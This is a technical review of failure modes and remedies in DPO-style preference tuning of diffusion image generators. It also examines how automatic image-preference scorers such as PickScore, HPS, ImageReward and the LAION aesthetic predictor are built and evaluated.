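Whether this matters depends on where the lost probability goes. The optimal solution to the original objective multiplies an image's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(c)$, so an image should become more likely if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(c)$ and less likely if it falls below. This threshold is a kind of average reward over the reference model's images, weighted towards the best of them. If a winner has a reward of 2, a loser has a reward of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the winner should gain probability and the loser should lose it. If the threshold is 3, both should lose probability, because the reference model can already make better images than either. If it is 0, both should gain.

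The preference label is equally consistent with all three cases. Cancelling $Z(c)$ made DPO computable but also removed the threshold. If people had compared every possible image, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine which case holds, but Pick-a-Pic v2 has only about 15 pairs per prompt. When both errors rise, probability is moving to images outside the pair, and no term in the loss depends on whether those images are good.

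In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu and colleagues trained SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 updates. Denoising errors tended to rise for both the preferred and the rejected images, even though the margin between the errors widened as intended. As training continued, sample images became oversaturated and distorted, with texture artifacts. In longer runs, PickScore and HPSv2 scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Diffusion-DPO training of SD 1.5 usually stops at about 1,000 updates, which may be why the damage is less obvious in published models.

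### Likelihood displacement in language models

Researchers who apply DPO to language models had already seen the same behaviour, which they call likelihood displacement or probability displacement. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall towards zero during training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation and list about a dozen papers that report the behaviour.

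Two different objectives lead to the same DPO loss. The intended one penalises departures from the reference model over all possible answers, while the other penalises them only on the answers in the dataset. In the second objective, each of those answers adds a penalty proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. This penalty is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$, not at $t = 1$. If at least one answer outside the dataset has a reward as high as those inside it, which is almost certain when a prompt has only two recorded answers, every optimal solution cuts the recorded answers to at most 37% of their probability under the reference model.

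Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, has the form of DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each answer, equal to the original $\beta$ divided by $t$. As an answer's probability falls, its $\beta$ grows, which counteracts the fall. They tested SquaredPO on a language model that summarises Reddit posts and found that it reduced displacement while performing about as well as DPO. Diffusion models do not provide the exact probabilities used in the argument, but their DPO loss has the same form, so using denoising errors instead probably does not avoid the problem.

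### Limiting the loser's influence

Raising the loser's error can raise the winner's because one network denoises both images, for the same prompt and at the same noise level. Fu and colleagues' remedy, which gives *Diffusion-SDPO* its name, multiplies the loser's part of each gradient by a factor $\lambda$. To derive it, they leave out the sigmoid, which scales both parts equally, and consider a plain gradient step of size $\eta$. Writing $L_w$ and $L_l$ for the two denoising errors, the step is

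$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\big(\nabla L_w - \lambda\nabla L_l\big)$$

To first order, the winner's error changes by

$$\Delta L_w \approx \nabla L_w\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\big(\|\nabla L_w\|^2 - \lambda\,\nabla L_w\cdot\nabla L_l\big)$$

The first term in the bracket always lowers the winner's error. The second raises it whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Requiring the total change to be zero or negative gives

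$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla L_w\|^2}{\nabla L_w\cdot\nabla L_l}$$

when the dot product is positive, and no limit when it is not. Suppose the loser's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the winner's and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The dot product is then 1.2 times the winner's squared length, so any $\lambda$ above 0.83 raises the winner's error. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO has $\lambda = 1$.

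Comparing gradients over all of the network's weights is expensive. In Fu and colleagues' test it lengthened a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. They therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, the predicted noise. With the squared error halved, as they write it, each of these is simply the predicted noise minus the true noise, which training has already computed. The safeguard becomes

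$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the output gradients for winner and loser. The code clips $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 when the dot product is zero or negative.

The slack $\mu$, also between 0 and 1, allows for the difference between the two kinds of gradient. The true limit is $\|g_w\|^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$ times a factor $\rho$ that depends on how the weights affect each output. The safeguard therefore works only where $\rho$ is at least $1-\mu$, and Fu and colleagues do not track $\rho$ during training. They choose $\mu$ by experiment, using 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 and 0.6 on SDXL. The derivation also covers one pair at a time, whereas each of their updates averages over 2,048 pairs. The version they train with is therefore closer to a well-motivated heuristic than to the guarantee they describe, which is that the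 winner's error will not rise, to first order.

The safeguard seems to work. With it, the winner's error dropped early in training and stayed low. On SD 1.5, the average scorer win rate against the untuned model rose from 66.8% for plain Diffusion-DPO to 77.3%, and on SDXL from 54.3% to 57.6%. A version that held $\lambda$ constant throughout training gave roughly two thirds of the improvement in PickScore and HPSv2 on SD 1.5, so more of the benefit comes from weakening the loser's gradient than from adjusting it pair by pair.

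The largest effect was on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, which Fu and colleagues tuned on 186,000 pairs of their own. Plain Diffusion-DPO lowered its score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear, from 0.66 to 0.23. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth prevented this collapse but left the model almost unchanged, with a score of 0.66. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, the score rose to 0.71. This is good evidence that the safeguard prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that plain Diffusion-DPO cannot improve FLUX.1-dev, because a learning rate between those two might have done so.

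### What the loser contributes

Removing the loser from the loss, rather than just weakening its gradient, reduces training to SFT on the winners. In Fu and colleagues' tests on SD 1.5, SFT did about as well as Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard, scoring 0.2168 against 0.2174 on PickScore, 0.2838 against 0.2827 on HPSv2, and 0.66 against 0.62 on ImageReward. On SDXL, SFT scored below the untuned model on all five metrics, while Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard scored above it on all five, though the aesthetic score barely moved.

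The training images probably explain the difference. Many of the pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 came from SD 1.5 and similar models, so imitating the better ones improves SD 1.5 but lowers SDXL's quality towards theirs. A comparison between two mediocre pictures can still show what makes one better than the other. Training can use that information to surpass both pictures only if it contrasts the winner with the loser. However, a model trained this way can also drift towards images that nobody has compared.

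### A sigmoid that stops learning early

The sigmoid in the DPO loss gives little weight to pairs the model already separates. In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues argue that this suits language models, which only need to make one answer clearly more probable than another, but not image generators, whose fine detail improves through many small updates. They call the resulting early slowdown in training pseudo-convergence.

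Their loss removes the factor $\bar\beta$ in front of the gradient and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, limited at both ends:

$$w = \text{clip}\big(0.2\,\bar\beta(d^w-d^l) + 0.5,\;\; 0.01,\;\; 1\big)$$

The floor of 0.01 keeps every pair contributing a little. Removing the factor in front allows an ordinary SFT learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$.

The straight line itself prolongs learning less than this account suggests. When the argument of the sigmoid in the loss is 1.0, the linear weight is 0.30 and the sigmoid weight is 0.27. At 3.0, the linear weight has already reached its floor of 0.01, while the sigmoid weight is still 0.047. The linear weight becomes the larger of the two again only when the argument passes about 4.6. The new rule therefore learns more slowly than the old one, at the same $\bar\beta$, from pairs that the model has separated fairly well. Li and colleagues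 did find that training with the linear weight gave a higher PickScore than training with a sigmoid on a subset of the data, so the shape may help for some other reason.

Other parts of the method seem to explain the longer learning better. The final effective $\beta$ for SD 1.5 is 250, a tenth of the value the paper gives as typical. With this $\beta$, the same errors that gave an argument of 3.0 give an argument of 0.3 and a linear weight of 0.44. The method also replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the model in training. Each update moves the reference 0.5% of the way towards the current model, so it trails by a couple of hundred updates. $d^w$ and $d^l$ then measure change from a recent version of the model, so they stay small and the weight stays near 0.5. A faster-moving average, at 1% or 10% per update, did worse than a frozen reference.

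With all of these changes together, SD 1.5 reached an average PickScore of 0.2177 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, against 0.2119 for Diffusion-DPO.

### The frozen reference and unequal noise levels

Kang and colleagues also update the reference model during training, for a somewhat different reason. They argue that a frozen reference limits exploration and leaves tuned models only subtly different from the original. They first tried copying the current model into the reference every 32 updates, but the model lost the ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that the reference itself deteriorates, so staying close to it no longer protects the model.

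One solution is to stop updating the reference once its drift from the original pretrained model passes a threshold. The drift is estimated as the absolute difference between the two models' denoising errors on a few winning images from the current batch. On SD 1.5 this raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate across five scorers from 69.4% to 76.8%. Resetting the reference to the original model at the threshold, instead of freezing it, gave only 69.6% even with the method's other changes in place, so the benefit depends on letting the reference stay some distance from the original.

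A moving reference has a drawback that neither paper's results fully show. In the original objective, $\beta$ controls the tuned model's distance from the pretrained model, and staying close preserves variety and general ability. Once the reference moves, $\beta$ controls only the distance from the current reference. Kang and colleagues' threshold limits how far the reference can move, though the tuned model can still move beyond that limit. The moving average in *Linear-DPO* has no such limit.

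The other fault that Kang and colleagues address is that the loss treats all timesteps alike, so it gets its weakest signal about composition. They divided the timesteps into ten intervals, sampled 500 validation pairs for each, and measured the average size of the implicit reward. It was much smaller at the noisiest steps, as expected, since the noise in an almost pure-noise input is easy to predict, which leaves little room for two models to differ. But generation begins at those steps, and earlier research found that they determine the layout and content of a picture, while later steps fill in texture.

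Kang and colleagues make two changes. They sample the noisy steps more often, and they restore the timestep weight $\lambda(t)$ that earlier work had treated as constant:

$$\lambda(t) = 1 + \alpha\cdot\text{norm}\big(1/\sqrt{\text{SNR}(t)}\big)$$

Here SNR is the ratio of image signal to noise at step $t$, "norm" rescales the values over all timesteps, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 2. The weight never falls below 1 because it also multiplies $\beta$, so a small value would weaken the constraint on the model at that timestep. Together, the two changes raised the win rate by two points to 78.8%. Sampling noisy steps more often without the other changes lowered it to 67.8%, below plain Diffusion-DPO.

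Kang and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward predicted human preferences. On 5,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set, they counted how often the preferred image had the higher implicit reward. The released Diffusion-DPO model for SD 1.5 ranked 48.3% of pairs correctly, no better than chance, while Diffusion-DPO with all their changes ranked 60.1% correctly. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since the implicit reward for one timestep is a rough estimate. Still, DPO is supposed to improve the generator by making it a good classifier of preferences. Scorers rated the tuned model's images above the original's on about two thirds of prompts, even though the tuned model could not classify unseen pairs.

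### When the loser becomes more likely

The margin can also widen while both images gain probability. Wu, Huang and colleagues observed this in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (ICCV 2025) with D3PO, a relative of Diffusion-DPO that generates two images for a prompt, uses a scorer to pick the winner, and applies the DPO loss to the individual denoising steps that produced them. They trained it with three different scoring rules, one of which measured how well an image file compresses. In every case the loser's probability relative to the reference model kept rising.

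Their method, Revised DPO, adds a penalty inside the sigmoid. If $\delta$ is the usual DPO argument for one denoising step, the intended loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\delta + k\,\min\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\Big)\right)$$

The extra term is zero unless the loser is more likely than under the reference model. With the default $k=100$, a loser that is 1% more likely reduces the argument by about 1. The published formula has a minus sign in front of $k$, which would reward a more likely loser, but the plus sign matches what the paper describes and plots. Revised DPO also changes how it labels each denoising step, scoring the step by how much it changes the expected reward.

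Adding only the penalty to D3PO raised the average aesthetic score on animal prompts from 6.46 to 7.33. The same aesthetic scorer had picked the winning images during training, so this shows that the penalty helps the model optimise its training signal, but it is much weaker evidence that the pictures are better. Training collapsed at a penalty weight of 10,000.

A loser is only worse than its partner, so if both images are better than what the model usually makes, the optimal solution raises the probability of both. Wu and colleagues present a more likely loser as a safety risk because rejected images may contain violence or distortions, but that is too strong as a general rule. With Fu and colleagues' safeguard, for example, the loser's denoising error falls along with the winner's, though by less. Revised DPO penalises roughly this behaviour, yet the scores improve under the safeguard.

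The two papers report opposite drifts, with both images becoming less likely in one and the loser becoming more likely in the other. The loss permits either drift, and the training data may explain the difference. D3PO trains the model on images it has just generated, which it was already likely to produce, while offline human-labelled DPO uses a fixed dataset of other models' images.

### Diffusion-KTO, DSPO and MaPO

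Three other variants often serve as baselines, and each changes a different ingredient of the loss.

Diffusion-KTO replaces preference pairs with a label of liked or disliked on each image, which is easier to collect. It passes the implicit reward through a utility function borrowed from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

DSPO keeps the pairs but derives its loss from score matching, the principle behind ordinary diffusion training, so that fine-tuning pursues the same kind of target as pretraining. In practice, according to Fu and colleagues, it gives the winner more and more weight as training proceeds. This seems to prevent much of the damage that their safeguard repairs. Adding the safeguard to Diffusion-DPO produced images that scorers preferred to the unmodified version's 67.9% of the time, but adding it to DSPO achieved only 52.0%.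 (For DMPO, a variant that changes the direction of the KL divergence, the figure was 68.9%, and there the winner's error had drifted upwards just as in Diffusion-DPO.)

MaPO drops the reference model. Its designers were concerned that preference data may look quite unlike anything the reference model produces, in which case staying close to the reference conflicts with learning the preferences. MaPO gives the winner its own fixed weight in the loss. Without a reference model to run, a training step took Fu and colleagues 162 seconds instead of 183. They argue that the lack of a reference also makes it harder to judge whether an error is large or small. On SD 1.5, MaPO scored below their safeguarded Diffusion-DPO on all five scorers.

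### One ranking for everybody

All of the pairwise losses above inherit the Bradley-Terry model's single scale of quality. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, object that human preferences can be cyclic. For example, three equally large groups of people might rank the same three images differently. The first group prefers the photograph, then the painting, then the cartoon; the second prefers the painting, then the cartoon, then the photograph; and the third prefers the cartoon, then the photograph, then the painting. Overall, two thirds of people prefer the photograph to the painting, two thirds prefer the painting to the cartoon, and two thirds prefer the cartoon to the photograph, which no set of scores can reproduce.

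Hu and colleagues replace scores with $P(x \succ x' \mid c)$, the probability that people prefer one image to another. They treat training as a game between two generators, where each is trained to make images that people prefer to the other's, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can do better by changing its output. If the penalty is ignored, the equilibrium in the example is to make photographs, paintings and cartoons equally often. A generator that made only photographs would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that made only cartoons.

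To approach the equilibrium, their method, Diff.-NPO, repeatedly trains the model on its own images. For each prompt it generates eight, ranks them, and takes the best and worst as winner and loser. Let $m$ be the loser's denoising error minus the winner's under a given model. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\bar\beta\,\big[m_\theta - \gamma\,m_{\text{ref}} - (1-\gamma)\,m_{\text{prev}}\big]\Big)$$

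where "prev" is the model from the previous round. At $\gamma=1$ this is the Diffusion-DPO loss, applied to freshly generated pairs. At $\gamma=0$ the model compares itself only with its previous version. An even mixture gave the best overall scores. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts with SD 1.5, it had an average win rate of 78.5% against the untuned model, compared with 74.8% for $\gamma=1$.

This experiment does not test the objection that motivated it, because its labels for a set of images cannot be circular. Five scorers rank the eight images, and the method averages their rankings into a single order. The improvement over $\gamma = 1$ must therefore come from something else, most obviously from the previous model's share in the reference. In that respect Diff.-NPO agrees with Kang and colleagues and with *Linear-DPO*, which also found that a reference allowed to move within limits works better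 than a frozen one. Finding out whether circular preferences are common enough among images to matter would take repeated human choices among the same sets of images.

### People and scorers as judges of the remedies

The evidence for these remedies comes from automatic measures. Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues (in *Linear-DPO*) and Wu and colleagues used no human judges. The main comparisons by Kang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues rely on the same five scorers: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. Any comparisons they make with Diffusion-KTO, DSPO and MaPO also rely on automatic measures.

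This weakens some results more than others. FLUX.1-dev collapsed so severely under plain Diffusion-DPO, on every measure including object counts and placement, that a human study would hardly have reversed the result. But a difference of 0.006 in PickScore between two working models could reflect a change in style that PickScore happens to favour. The evidence is weakest for Revised DPO and Diff.-NPO, because scorers chose the winners in training and then judged the finished models. Diff.-NPO used the same five scorers for both.

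## What PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and aesthetic predictors measure

The five scorers used in most of those comparisons each reduce an image to one number, but they were trained on data from different people doing different tasks. CLIP, the oldest, was trained without any judgements of quality. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its caption would have similar vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor start from CLIP and add human judgements. ImageReward does the same with BLIP, another model trained on images and text.

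### PickScore

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that generated images and recorded which ones users preferred. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. The team found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and banned those who made judgements unreasonably fast. In trials, users were more engaged and agreed with each other more when the app showed two images with a tie option than when it showed four images or left out ties.

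The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of SDXL and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned SD 1.5), at various guidance scales. PickScore's training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts, about 16 examples per prompt. Because the winner stays on screen, one good image can appear in many consecutive comparisons, so the examples carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Pick-a-Pic v2 is a later and larger release.

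PickScore itself is CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, fine-tuned on these choices. Its score for prompt $c$ and image $x$ is an inner product:

$$s(c,x) = T\,\big(E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)\big)$$

The two encoders turn the prompt and the image into vectors, and $T$ is a learned multiplier. A softmax converts the scores of two images into a predicted probability that the user chose the first:

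$$\hat p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

Training minimises the KL divergence between this prediction and the user's choice, which is coded as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or 0.5 each for a tie. For pairs with a winner, this equals the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss for a tie is zero when the two scores are equal and 0.12 when they differ by 1, so training on ties brings the scores closer. Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, to keep a few popular prompts from dominating.

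The PickScore averages of 0.21 to 0.23 in DPO papers leave out the scale factor $T$, which is usually about 100 in CLIP models. At that value, the 0.0058 gap between *Linear-DPO* and Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 corresponds to a 64% chance that a user would pick the higher-scoring image.

### What "superhuman" means

Kirstain and colleagues tested several scorers on 500 pairs, each with a different prompt from a different user. PickScore was 70.5% accurate, human annotators 68.0%, the first version of HPS 66.7%, ImageReward 61.1% and CLIP-H 60.8%. The aesthetic predictor was 56.8% accurate, the same as chance.

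Chance is above 50% because of how the test scores ties. A prediction earns a full point if it matches the user's label and half a point if only one of the two is a tie. Calling every pair a tie would therefore earn 56.8% if 13.6% of the test pairs were ties, a share close to the 12% in Pick-a-Pic v2. For each scorer, the team chose the threshold for declaring a tie that worked best on validation data. The aesthetic predictor may have ended up calling every pair a tie.

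The paper describes PickScore's result as superhuman, but the annotators it beat were friends and colleagues of the research team who were guessing which image another user had chosen. They saw only the prompt and the two images, and the prompt may have captured only part of the user's idea. Kirstain and colleagues themselves note that the model outperforms a person who doesn't know the user's context, idea and motivation. PickScore didn't know these either, but it had learned from more than half a million choices by the same population of users. With 500 test pairs, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is also about two points, which makes PickScore's 2.5-point lead over people uncertain, though its ten-point lead over CLIP-H is secure.

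### PickScore as a judge of models and a selector of images

PickScore looks better when used to compare whole models. Kirstain and colleagues generated images for 100 COCO captions with nine models (three generators, each at three guidance scales) and asked people to rank the images. The models' win rates according to PickScore correlated at 0.917 with their win rates according to people. For FID the correlation was −0.900, probably because people liked the more vivid images from higher guidance scales, which look less like COCO photographs.

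A larger test used about 14,000 choices by users of the app, covering 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale. The team used these choices to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses, and then did the same with each scorer's predictions. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H. PickScore had an advantage in this test because it had been trained on choices from the same app.

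A scorer can also improve a generator's output without training, by choosing the best of many images. For each of 100 prompts, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, using five starting noises and 20 templates that added phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Annotators preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time, to a random image from the unmodified prompt 71.4% of the time, to a random image from the templates 82.0% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's choice 85.1% of the time. The aesthetic predictor's choice therefore seems to have been no better than a random image from the templates.

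Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than CLIP-H did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, likewise describe PickScore as mainly measuring aesthetic appeal. This may partly reflect how people vote. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on a public site where users vote between images, but fourth of 11 leading models when Ban and colleagues checked images against long prompts detail by detail. If people give little weight to such details when choosing, a scorer that predicts their choices well will also give them little weight.

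### HPS v2

For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors at 20 to 25 yuan an hour, 50 to rank images and seven to check the work. They collected 798,090 choices over 433,760 images, drawn from nine generators and the COCO photographs. Most of the training data consists of rankings of four images, each made by one person and yielding six pairwise choices.

Under the written guidelines, annotators were to weigh both looks and fit to the prompt, but to prefer an attractive image over a badly distorted one even if the distorted one fit the prompt better. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred, malformed one. Annotators were to decide by fit to the prompt mainly when two images looked about equally good.

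Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite each user-written prompt from DiffusionDB as a plain sentence. About 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention the website ArtStation, and the team considered such style words unfair to generators that had never trained on them. They criticised Pick-a-Pic on similar grounds, because 34.9% of its examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, and those prompts make up only 4.7% of the distinct ones. PickScore's weighting by prompt frequency should offset much of this imbalance. The standard Diffusion-DPO loss has no such weighting, so any similar imbalance in Pick-a-Pic v2 carries over into the tuned model.

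HPS v2 and PickScore use the same version of CLIP, the same softmax loss and the same number of training steps, so they differ mostly in whose choices they learned from. The published HPS v2 score is the cosine similarity times 100, though many DPO papers leave out the 100. Average scores vary little between models. On prompts for animation-style images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 27.26, Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages 27.48 and the best of 20 models averages 28.24.

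HPS v2 is 83.3% accurate on its own test set, compared with 79.8% for PickScore, 76.8% for the aesthetic predictor and 74.0% for ImageReward. Two human annotators agree on 78.1% of the pairs, and one annotator agrees with the group's average ranking 85.0% of the time. The second figure is a fairer comparison for a model that has learned from many people, and HPS v2 falls slightly below it.

### ImageReward

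ImageReward's training data consists of 136,892 image pairs for 8,878 prompts, also from DiffusionDB. A data annotation company helped recruit the annotators, most of whom had at least a college-level education. For each prompt, they rated four to nine images on fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt, then ranked the images by overall preference. Inspectors checked each annotation and sent invalid ones back.

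CLIP-based scorers encode the prompt and the image separately, each as one vector, and then compare the two vectors. ImageReward instead uses BLIP to combine text and image features through cross-attention, and a small network turns the result into a score. It is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The model overfitted quickly, and training worked best with 70% of the transformer layers frozen.

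ImageReward scores have no upper or lower limit. Averages for six generators ran from −1.24 for CogView 2 to 0.26 for Openjourney, a community model. This spread is much wider than that of PickScore or HPS v2, so a gain of 0.05 is much smaller on ImageReward's scale than on PickScore's.

*ImageReward* reports an accuracy of 65.1% for its scorer on 6,399 test pairs, compared with 57.8% for untuned BLIP, 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP. Human agreement is not much higher. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two members of the research team did so 71.2% of the time. Much of the scorer's remaining error is probably due to disagreement between people, which no scorer that assigns one number to an image can predict.

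### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image vector that predicts the rating people would give an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Papers on DPO report aesthetic scores on this scale. The predictor takes only the image as input, so a beautiful picture of a horse gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a horse or a car.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed the history of LAION's aesthetic predictor from code, data and an unlisted YouTube video. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher and the founder of the non-profit LAION, built it alone. He chose the architecture by looking at the results and weighted the datasets according to what he called his "subjective taste". He invited others to improve on it, but as of January 2026 LAION had not released a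 successor.

The ratings come from three groups:

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530, mostly photographs | Members of an online photography contest, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

These ratings measure slightly different things. Contest members judged how well a photograph met a challenge's theme, while the enthusiasts rated each image on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that training on them together mixes relative scores with absolute ones. Most generated images in the training data have a rating from just one person. The predictor gives its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits, which is unsurprising given these sources.

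### HPSv3 and vision-language models

By 2025 the images used to train these scorers had become dated. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images, adding high-quality photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Nine to 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs taken from Midjourney users' choices. For training, the team kept only the newly annotated pairs on which confidence in the winner was at least 95%. They also added 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward.

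HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also takes images as input. Its output for an image is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single score, and the predicted preference averages over both curves:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2\mid c) = \iint \text{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal N(r_1\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal N(r_2\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

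If the two images' mean scores differ by 2 and there is no spread, the image with the higher mean has an 88% chance of winning. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. The model can thus make less confident predictions on difficult pairs, which reduces the penalty from a doubtful label. Using this method instead of an ordinary ranking loss raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set.

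The data seem to matter more than the larger model. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's architecture on Pick-a-Pic alone, it scored 70.6% on that dataset, almost the same as PickScore achieved with CLIP. The full HPSv3 reached only 66.8% on ImageReward's test set.

HPSv3 has an even wider scale, and average scores on its benchmark range from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 5.31 on that benchmark, whereas *Linear-DPO* reports 12.18 for the untuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Different prompts and sampling settings probably explain most of the gap, which is a good reason not to compare averages from different papers.

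Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested how often scorers give an image a higher score with a correct caption than with a wrong one. On two tests of spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, PickScore's accuracy was 51.7% and 50.6%, HPS v2's was 48.9% and 50.0%, and ImageReward's was 51.8% and 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. These three scorers did far better when the wrong caption added an object or attribute, with accuracy of 82% to 96%. HPSv3 reached 79.1% and 85.9% on the spatial tests.

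The test is somewhat unfair to scorers that learned only from pairs of images with a shared prompt, because their training doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. But CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was also close to chance on both spatial tests. The CLIP-based scorers probably got this weakness from CLIP.

Su and colleagues also concluded that preference training had weakened the vision-language model that HPSv3 is built on, because an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.2% and 97.0% on the same spatial tests. According to the HPSv3 paper, HPSv3 started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The conclusion still looks right, because Su and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained a smaller model.

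The newest scorer in the line, *HPSv3++* (2026), starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and adds 212,000 pairs for which people judged looks and fit to the prompt separately. All the images in these pairs come from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. Accuracy on HPSv3's test set rises to 86.7%, and on the new data it is 79.1% for looks and 88.1% for fit to the prompt. The last two figures probably overstate agreement with people, because the team discarded a human label whenever both HPSv3 and another vision-language model disagreed with it. This removed nearly a third of the labels before the data was split into training and test sets.

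### Good at ranking models, poor at single pairs

Ma and colleagues compared the scorers on four test sets and also measured how closely each scorer's ranking of generators matched the human ranking. In the last column, 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPD v2 (HPS v2's data) | HPDv3 (HPSv3's data) | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
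| CLIP-H | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% | 59.9% | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 61.6% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPS v2 | 63.8% | 65.7% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 0.94 |

PickScore is seven points ahead of HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic and about four behind it on the other two older test sets. Each has learned the taste of its own annotators along with whatever is common to everyone. (The older Pick-a-Pic figures match those of Kirstain and colleagues, with half points for ties, so HPSv3's 72.8% is comparable only if Ma and colleagues counted ties in the same way.)

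The scorers look much better in the last column than in the others. ImageReward is right on only 58.6% of the pairs in HPDv3, yet its ranking of the generators has a correlation of 0.77 with the human one. In its own paper, it ranked six generators in the same order as people did, despite its 65% accuracy on pairs. This is possible because errors on single pairs can cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A's image to model B's on 60% of prompts, and a scorer agrees with them on 65% of pairs regardless of which model made the better image. It will then score A's image higher on $0.6\times0.65 + 0.4\times0.35 = 53\%$ of prompts. The margin is small, but over 1,000 prompts chance would reverse it only about 3% of the time.

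A scorer's errors cancel out across prompts only if they don't favour one model. If the scorer overrates one model's style, adding prompts will only make a wrong ranking look more certain. Ranking is also easier when the models are far apart. The aesthetic predictor reaches 0.76 without using the prompt, which suggests that ranking generators as different as Stable Diffusion 2.0 and FLUX.1-dev is not a very demanding test.

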